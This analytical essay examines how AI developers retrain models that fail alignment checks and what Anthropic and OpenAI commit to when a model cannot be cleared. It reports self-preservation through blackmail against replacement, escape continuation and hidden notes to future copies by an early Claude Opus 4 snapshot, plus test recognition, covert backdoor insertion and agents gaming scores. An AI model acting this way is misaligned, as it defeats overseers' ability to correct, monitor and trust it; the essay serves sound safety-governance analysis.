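Developers can also train against a check without meaning to. In its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that some training pressure had probably discouraged Claude Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning, which Anthropic's monitors read. Staff had miscommunicated about the practice, and the miscommunication became clear only when METR asked questions while reviewing the report. Anthropic has since moved away from the practice in newer models.

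The obvious remedy is a held-out check, which plays no part in training or in choosing between versions. If the model with a 68% chance of misalignment takes a held-out check as accurate as the old check originally was, passing lowers that chance to about 18% and failing raises it to about 97%. This assumes that nothing the model learned about passing the old check helps it pass the new one. If it has learned to recognise tests in general, passing the new check is much weaker evidence of alignment.

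It is also hard to keep a held-out check separate from training. *nostalgebraist's shortform* notes that when such a check blocks a release, the developer presumably tries to fix the model, and the check has then started to guide training. As a compromise, it suggests running some checks much less often, ideally once, after all other work is finished. A developer that expects several failures would therefore need several unused checks.

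### The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot

Anthropic's development of Claude Opus 4 is a well-documented case of repeated failure and retraining. Anthropic reported in the model's 2025 system card that it had asked Apollo Research, an outside organisation, to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that told it to pursue some goal "at any cost". The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms.

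Apollo thought that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. It still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version "either internally or externally".

Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests and found the increase over Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. It attributed the results mostly to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts. After making several rounds of changes during training and restoring a relevant dataset it had accidentally left out, Anthropic believed it had largely mitigated the problem.

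In Anthropic's favour, its engineers had found a missing dataset that could explain the failures, so there was good reason to think that the recipe had changed. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It inferred from similar scenarios, including some in its own automated audit, that the model now behaved roughly like others it had deployed. This was a missed opportunity because Apollo, as Anthropic later noted, had not shared the full details of its tests, which made them about as close to a held-out check as the company was likely to get.

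Retraining did not remove every problem Anthropic found. If Claude Opus 4 believed it had already begun a viable escape from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic found that ordinary training barely penalised this, and it added targeted mitigations so late that the behaviour was still largely present at release. The company relied instead on its security and on evidence that its models rarely start such attempts. In a test that Anthropic designed to leave the model no option except blackmail or accepting its replacement, Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs, even when emails in the scenario stated that the replacement would share its values.

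Nostalgebraist doubted that this process could stop the release of a misaligned model. If a company keeps testing snapshots until one passes, nostalgebraist argued, the released model may just be the first to pass by luck, and may have the same tendencies as the other snapshots on similar tests that the company didn't run. Or the model may be deceptive enough to behave well whenever it is tested, in which case the system card would look much the same.

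Two people who co-wrote Anthropic's assessment replied. The first said the real stopping rule was to continue until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining issue was "severe enough to be worth delaying the launch over". The team gave more weight to tests that had not informed training, but it had not deliberately ignored any test until the end. The first also thought that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point during development, when Anthropic examined many snapshots of it. The second said that the team kept adapting its tests, so a model could not pass by memorising a fixed set. The second accepted that the problem would return in another form, with developers iterating until their best testers could no longer draw out bad behaviour, but did not think the team had iterated very hard on this model.

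Anthropic's later account supports that last claim. Test results mainly influenced broad choices, such as how much training to devote to harmlessness. Engineers created a few dozen training prompts with the same tool that ran the automated audit, but these had no noticeable effect on the model, even in the narrow areas they targeted. On this evidence, Anthropic used its checks on Opus 4 more for selection and diagnosis than for direct training. The stopping rule is harder to defend as a safeguard, because it depends on weighing the seriousness of a problem against the drawbacks of delay, and Anthropic judges both.

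### Evaluation awareness

Retraining can teach a model to behave well only in tests. If engineers penalise it for cheating in artificial scenarios, it may learn to avoid cheating only in scenarios that look similar.

In the automated audit of Claude Opus 4, about 5% of conversations contained clear written signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Usually it had noticed something obvious, such as how odd it would be for anyone to give an AI model so much power over an important decision. Anthropic saw little change in the model's behaviour in these cases and found this slightly reassuring. However, the 5% figure counts only conversations in which the model expressed this awareness. Nostalgebraist made a similar criticism, and a co-author replied that the team had gone beyond counting such remarks, with encouraging results, but not rigorously enough to present them as substantial evidence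 of safety.

Anthropic also tested what a model could do with such awareness. The testers told the model to insert a backdoor at least once over a long series of tasks, but never in a task that someone was auditing. Each task came with a message from either a set of evaluations, which were audited, or real users, who were not. Across 5,000 tasks, with no written reasoning allowed, Opus 4 succeeded in 75.3% of attempts and Sonnet 3.7 in 6.3%. Without the messages, Opus 4 never succeeded in a series of 500 tasks or more. The evaluation messages were easy to recognise and the model was following instructions, so the result is weak evidence of its propensities. It does indicate that the ability to tell tests from real use can improve a lot from one model to the next.

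Anthropic saw warning signs of evaluation awareness in its next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, while reviewers were still working on the report. It expected that models in the relatively near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment assessments. Its August 2026 Risk Report still treats the assessment as reliable when a model can tell it is being tested. A developer that makes this argument after several rounds of retraining needs evidence that the retraining did not make the model better at recognising tests.

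### Whether fixes generalise

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that retraining can work. In the study, teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of failure in small open models with at most about 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, reward hacking, power-seeking and sycophancy, which in this study meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and saw the score.

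The researchers designed the scoring to reward a general change in behaviour. They used three to five benchmarks for each failure and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed on each one. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test examples. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

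For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents did not know existed. The improvement carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The researchers then ran Petri, an automated audit designed to draw out bad behaviour in conversations of one, three or five turns, whose results they had not used for selection. The retrained models did better on almost every failure at each length. However, when the agents optimised against just one benchmark, the result did not generalise, so a developer that retrains a model to pass the test it failed may not have fixed the underlying problem.

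The reductions were often partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Chen and colleagues point out that the best score for each failure came from roughly 150 attempts, so it probably overstates the method's quality. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. As retraining gets cheaper, a developer could go through far more than three rounds before it has a pass to report.

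The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. In others, agents built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the AI reviewer. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported, though they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

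In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being evaluated, which addresses one of the main ways a fix can mislead. But the agent was optimising the model's score on a Petri audit, so Petri was no longer a held-out check, and 65% is the best result from many attempts guided by that same score.

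Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. Chen and colleagues consider them relatively safe to hand to AI agents because fixes are tested against benchmarks set in advance rather than left to human judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) addresses harder cases, in which neither people nor AI systems can easily tell whether alignment research is correct. It argues that such research could look compelling and still contain systematic errors, even if no AI system was trying to sabotage it. The developer would then wrongly believe that it had aligned its next model.

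Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer that corrects a snapshot early and then trains it further for coding or research would need to run the alignment checks again at the end, preferably including some it has not used before.

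## What developers say they will do when a model cannot be cleared

The corrected model may fail those last checks as well. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down what they will do when they cannot clear a model. Clearing a model means concluding, under the company's own procedure, that the company may train it further, use it internally or release it. Some of these statements are firm promises, and others are closer to declarations of intent.

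### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had the plainest rule, which was to pause training until the required protections were in place. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with version 2.0, which the company said kept the "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

That commitment lasted until February 2026, but Anthropic had already changed parts of the policy it depended on. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Under version 2.0, that ability became a "checkpoint" at which Anthropic would test the model further and prepare those safeguards faster. Version 2.0 also replaced tests fixed in advance with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was stricter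 in one respect, since it put the burden of proof on Anthropic, but outsiders can less easily say that a model has failed when there is no fixed test.

Two smaller updates followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard for ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, had to withstand. It argued that the dangers at that level came mostly from users who bypassed a model's safeguards or from sabotage by the AI itself, and depended little on an employee stealing the model. That argument is plausible, but a promise to stop until safeguards are adequate becomes easier to keep when the developer lowers the standard for adequacy, even if the wording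 of the promise stays the same.

Version 3.0 ended the unconditional commitment because Anthropic thought that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay work in only two situations, both of which depend on what competitors are doing. It writes that in any other case it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Anthropic added language to this effect in April 2026 and described the change as a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

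A company can pause its own work without a policy. The sentence has some value as a public statement, since employees and directors can ask whether Anthropic did consider a pause. But it would be very hard to show that Anthropic had broken it, and it sets no condition for resuming.

The firmer requirement in version 3.4 of the RSP is that Anthropic state in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified, and why. If a model still gave false accounts of its work after three rounds of retraining, and fell within the report's scope, Anthropic would have to publish the model's alignment results, estimate the remaining risk and weigh that risk against the benefits. If the benefits did not justify the risk, the RSP would leave the next step to the executives who approve the report.

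### OpenAI's rules at High and Critical capability

OpenAI forbids releasing a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders who oversee the Preparedness Framework, examines the safeguards and can recommend deployment or ask for more evidence. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose stronger ones or different deployment conditions. OpenAI tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

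That instruction makes sense when a filter lets through too many questions about pathogens, because engineers can improve the filter. When a model keeps failing alignment checks, the instruction leads the group towards adding restrictions around the model, and the listed options do not include giving the model up.

A model with Critical capability poses a kind of threat that has no ready precedent. For example, it might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. For all three areas it tracks, OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A company can specify a safeguard just by writing it down, but the framework also requires that safeguards for Critical models sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The fairest reading is probably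 that OpenAI must first write the standard and then meet it, though OpenAI would still be setting the standard for ending its own halt.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way because models were approaching or reaching those thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model Critical in cybersecurity under the existing framework and set out the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November 2026. It has announced changes in practice, including stronger monitoring across development, earlier alignment safeguards, and higher standards as it scales up post-training, when engineers shape a model's behaviour after its initial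 training.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under this framework, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. The framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

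The legal framework also treats loss of control as a separate risk, with three tiers. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory and does not tie a stop to any tier. It also does not say what happens to training when the remaining risk is unacceptable. It says a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which suggests that other models would not get this approval, but it explicitly prohibits only deployment.

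### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes an earlier check. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's guidelines for these cases cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

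This proposal would change what happens by default when nobody can clear a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, training continues until OpenAI finds that a model has reached Critical capability. The proposal would instead make training wait until OpenAI had written a safety case, whatever the model's level of capability, so an inconclusive alignment check could be a reason to stop. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. At the time, it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

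A safety case for training also doesn't have to show that the model is aligned. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that alignment is less certain during training, so it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes cut off from the internet at that stage. OpenAI could therefore make a case for continuing to train a model it knows is misaligned by arguing that the model can't reach anything important. That is defensible while engineers are still correcting the model, but it means a failed alignment check matters most when OpenAI wants to give the model more access.

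By November, OpenAI said it had already introduced safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its employees, and another before external release. For misalignment, the review before internal use is probably more important.

The November plan also includes an automatic stop. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's systems halt the work if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. A separate mechanism can cut off a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop leaves little room for interpretation, but it responds to a breach of containment, so a model that lied about its work inside the sandbox would not trigger it.

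OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor what the models are doing, which OpenAI finds harder as models improve. A model whose reasoning no longer revealed its plans might therefore fail to qualify even if it had passed every behavioural test.

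The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published. Altman and Brockman also leave open how anyone would enforce the limits.

OpenAI has used stronger language about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a post in which OpenAI wrote that it should not pursue a fully autonomous version "unless and until it can be done safely", and that any decision to go ahead must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. Like a stop condition, the statement makes not proceeding the default, but OpenAI would still need to decide what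 evidence of safety is enough.

### How the commitments compare

METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of frontier safety policies, and describes them as commitments to halt if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right mitigations are in place. The halt ends once those mitigations are in place. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also base their conditions on capabilities, while xAI is the exception because it sets a limit on lying. All five companies signed the Seoul commitments, which appear in the last row of the table.

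| Text | What stops or waits | How firm | What must be true before work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 RSP | Training, deployment | "Will" | Anthropic has defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 to 2.2 | Training, deployment | Commitment | Adequate safeguards are in place |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4, two competitor scenarios | Development, deployment | "Will delay" | Anthropic has a strong argument that risk is contained or has lost its lead; in the other scenario, it matches competitors' safety |
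| Anthropic, RSP 3.4, all other cases | Development, deployment | "Would strongly consider" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High capability | Release; for cybersecurity, also large-scale internal use | Requirement | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical capability | Development | "Halt" | OpenAI has specified safeguards, which must also be sufficient during development |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Release, some internal use | "Is not deployed" | Further measures sufficiently reduce the risk |
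| OpenAI, September 2026 proposal | Further frontier reinforcement learning | "Should be required" | Structured safety documentation exists |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Launch, large-scale internal use | Review beforehand | The company has reviewed a safety case |
| xAI, 2025 | Deployment | Requirement | The model lies in fewer than half of MASK cases |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Development, deployment | "Commit not to" | Mitigations keep risk below the company's own threshold |

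Only xAI's entry makes a change in the model's own behaviour the condition for going ahead. Under the others, a developer could leave the model as it is and strengthen the protections around it. This works when the developer wants to keep a dangerous ability for legitimate users. If the model deceives its overseers, the protections have to hold against the model itself, and the developer's evidence that they do may come partly from tests the model can recognise.

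The commitments are weakest on withdrawing a model after release. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the Preparedness Framework requires it to validate the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but doesn't require it to withdraw the model in the meantime. Anthropic's "strongly consider" sentence covers deployment and could lead to a withdrawal, but doesn't require one. A developer therefore has more discretion if it discovers misalignment after release than before.

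### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the RSP. These two make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. After approving the report, they inform the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

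The Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve a decision to go ahead only when a marginal risk argument plays a major role in it. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other developers' models already pose. It makes sense to require more approvals for accepting high risk on these grounds. But the requirement depends on which argument Anthropic makes. If a Risk Report concludes that the absolute risk is low, the two executives can approve it alone, even if the conclusion is a close call.

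Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a lot of influence over how the policy works in practice, because the same person proposes changes to it, interprets it, approves relevant training and deployment decisions, and receives reports that staff have broken it. Anthropic has added some checks. Staff can report a concern to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO, or to a director if the concern is about the RSO. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report without redactions, so many people inside the company could notice if the public version were misleading. Roughly once a year, an outside firm also reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The firm does not review the substance, so Anthropic could pass and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

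For internal deployment, the RSP relies on the RSO's approval beforehand and an explanation afterwards. It specifies no alignment check that a model must pass before Anthropic's employees start using it. If Anthropic begins using a sufficiently risky model between Risk Reports, the next report must describe how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The report could reveal a bad decision, but perhaps months after the model came into use. A separate requirement to publish an analysis within 30 days shortens that delay for the models it covers.

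The chief executive and the RSO can also propose changes to the policy itself. The Board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect. Anthropic amended the policy four times in the five months after the February 2026 rewrite. One amendment strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Another, in July, revised the threshold for automated research so that it would not count as crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up progress but other factors were slowing it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic's reason was that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. A company that could not clear a model under one definition could therefore adopt another if its Board agreed.

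### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model and whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI says explicitly that the group has no power to "filibuster", because leadership can act without waiting for its advice. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

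OpenAI's Board has more explicit power to intervene than Anthropic's does. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the Board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The directors could therefore stop a release that the chief executive has approved, but they would have to act against management while relying partly on it for information. The RSP gives Anthropic's directors no explicit power of reversal, although they could presumably overrule executives under ordinary corporate authority.

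OpenAI can amend the Preparedness Framework in the same way: the advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. For its legal framework, OpenAI presents material updates to the committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", then publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The public might therefore learn of a weaker rule only after OpenAI has begun to apply it, whereas Anthropic has to publish a change before or on the day it takes effect.

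The November 2026 plan did little to change who has the final say. OpenAI requires a safety review between stages, but it writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That wording doesn't make clear whether the group must approve a particular model for internal use.

### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

An outside reviewer can dispute a developer's conclusions. In its review of the August 2026 Risk Report, METR disagreed with Anthropic over whether the July models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research.

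The dispute mattered because both of Anthropic's firm promises to delay work apply only to models at that threshold, as does its duty to obtain a full external review of a heavily redacted report. METR could publish its disagreement, but these commitments would take effect only if Anthropic itself determined that a model had reached the threshold.

When an external review is mandatory, Anthropic has to choose reviewers who are likely to be candid and have no financial interest in the company. They receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the RSO have normally approved the report, so a reviewer who found a serious error would usually be asking Anthropic to reverse a decision it had already made. Anthropic wants to work towards having reviewers finish before the Board and the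 Trust examine the report, and it may require this later.

Evaluators who work inside a company can raise problems earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems, models saved during training and the staff responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

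METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies after training. Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to a model that has failed and been retrained. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting oversight, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted subversion in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, Apollo will see selected training checkpoints and records of interventions in training, which could show how many versions failed before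 one passed and what the engineers changed between versions.

Under the agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, although an unfavourable finding is not in itself a reason for removal. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the assessment. These terms seem reasonable for work on confidential systems, but readers may be unable to check the most important evidence for a conclusion.

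In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of organisations and welcomes OpenAI's agreeing to this without being forced to. He also argues that it falls short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators don't have the same access as an employee. OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary pledge AI companies made in September, and does not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reads that as a possible retreat and hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. His criticism seems fair, since evaluators whose access depends on the needs of an assessment can examine only what someone has already agreed to assess.

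Neither company's published policy gives an outsider the power to order a stop. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest, because it can withhold approval when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, but it is part of Anthropic's own governance. Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, but it has not given any third party that authority over its own models. Unless a regulator or court intervenes, outsiders can only advise the company and, within limits, tell the public what they found. Apollo advised against using the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot even internally. If Apollo's team at OpenAI gave the same advice about a model there, it would have much more evidence than Apollo had then, but OpenAI's leadership would still decide.

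## Exceptions tied to what competitors do

OpenAI's leaders might agree with that advice and still keep using the model, because they think stopping would let a company that takes fewer precautions take the lead. Some frameworks allow for this reasoning in a competitor clause, which lets a developer weaken or drop a safeguard or a pause because of what other developers do. Anthropic's first RSP had only a narrow exception for extreme emergencies, but later clauses apply to ordinary commercial rivals.

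### Clauses written before 2026

In versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, the competitor clause was a footnote. It applied if another developer had passed one of the RSP's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, since its models would add little to the existing danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

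A model without adequate safeguards had to wait unless a rival had already done something reckless. If Anthropic couldn't find out how a rival protected its models, it had no basis for using this exception.

OpenAI added a more detailed clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does not put comparable safeguards in place. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, provided that it:

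- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledges the change publicly
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

A rumour or forecast about a rival wouldn't be enough. But the last condition is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's safeguards only have to be more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI's filter stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20% (invented figures), OpenAI could weaken its own to 30% and still meet the condition. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

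Google DeepMind's clause was much looser. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended its safeguards to the whole industry, and said that whether the company adopted them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It didn't specify how similar those had to be, or what Google DeepMind would disclose if it didn't adopt the safeguards.

Meta's first framework, from the same month, had no separate competitor clause, but its thresholds could have a similar effect. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of its listed catastrophic scenarios if it couldn't reduce the risk. If a rival had already released a model that enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing unique and so had never reached the threshold. Meta then wouldn't need to announce an exception.

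### How small marginal risks add up

These clauses all depend on marginal risk. Suppose that five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the five chances are independent. (The figures are invented.)

> chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%
>
> the same chance if one developer stops = 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

Each developer can correctly claim that it adds less than two percentage points to the total risk. If all five continue for that reason, the world faces a risk of nearly one in ten, and no single company seems responsible for most of it.

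If one developer cut its risk to 0.5%, the total would fall only to about 8.2%, but if all five did, it would fall to about 2.5%. In the current RSP, Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company may well be unable to avoid the risks posed by the other four, but the five together could avoid all of them.

In arguing against a unilateral pause, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that pausing could raise the total risk, partly because the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the example, a developer that stops removes its own 2% risk, so the total would stay at 9.6% only if the risk from each of the other four rose from 2% to about 2.5%. That increase isn't absurd if the developer that stopped had been making its rivals safer. But the claim depends on the developer's influence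 over other companies, so showing that its own contribution to the risk is small doesn't support it.

Whether marginal risk is the right measure depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a terrorist group needs one poorly protected model and will use any it can get. Once one such model is public, a second adds very little risk, so a developer has a fairly good argument that its own filter no longer makes much difference. Misalignment risks, however, accumulate across companies, much as they do in the five-developer example. If one company's model is sabotaging the training of its successor, another company's model is no less likely to do the same.

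A rival's carelessness is therefore a weaker justification for an exception when a developer's model keeps failing alignment checks than when its filter lets through questions about pathogens. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between these cases, although its requirement not to increase overall risk should be harder to meet when the safeguards protect against OpenAI's own model.

If Anthropic determines that the absolute risk across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, the current RSP requires its Risk Report to compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and the steps Anthropic took to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. The old footnote required less disclosure, but it committed Anthropic to making a significant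 effort with the US government, whereas the current text requires only an account of whatever effort it made.

### Appendix A of the current RSP

Anthropic introduced Appendix A, on "Commitments Related to Competitors", in version 3.0 of its RSP in February 2026. The appendix describes when a duty to wait begins, whereas the old footnote described when Anthropic could relax one. Two of its three scenarios involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

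If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. This duty ends early if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

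This scenario is easier to leave than to enter, because Anthropic needs clear evidence about its rivals before the duty begins, but a change in its own belief is enough to end it. "Soon" and "significant" are also undefined. A three-month lead might be significant for a company that needs six weeks to fix a problem, but too short to help one that needs a year.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or one in development, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell. It must delay development and deployment until it does.

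This scenario requires evidence about every such competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to rule it out. If Anthropic were 80% confident in each of three rivals, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only about 51% confident in all three.

**General upleveling.** This scenario applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces the risks Anthropic prioritises significantly better than its own equivalent, and that Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match that standard, but it won't necessarily delay anything. This is the only scenario that doesn't mention highly capable models, so it could apply to a model well below the threshold. For example, if OpenAI introduced a cheap alignment test that a model could not recognise as a test, Anthropic would have to try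 to match it.

For a highly capable model, the duties to delay work out as follows.

| What Anthropic can establish about rivals | Does Anthropic have to delay? |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it has a strong argument that risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Some have one or soon will, and all of them can make a strong argument that risk is contained | Yes, until its overall safety matches theirs |
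| Some have one or soon will, and at least one has weak safeguards | No |
| The evidence about their progress or their safeguards is unclear | No clear duty; Anthropic uses its "best judgment" |

Anthropic gave the situation in the third row as its reason for rewriting the policy, and no scenario in Appendix A requires a delay there. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The fourth row may be the most common, because Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to determine whether a scenario applies.

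The old footnote required a company that knew little about its competitors to keep to its own safeguards, but under Appendix A such a company has no firm duty to delay.

Suppose a highly capable model still gives false accounts of its work after three rounds of retraining. If Anthropic were clearly in the lead, it would need to argue that the model had not learned dangerous goals or was otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. That would be hard with such a record, so Anthropic would probably delay unless the controls around the model were very strong. In the second scenario, Anthropic would compare its overall risk reduction with its competitors', so good security might make up for poor results on honesty. If a careless rival were close behind, Anthropic could continue without breaking either promise to delay.

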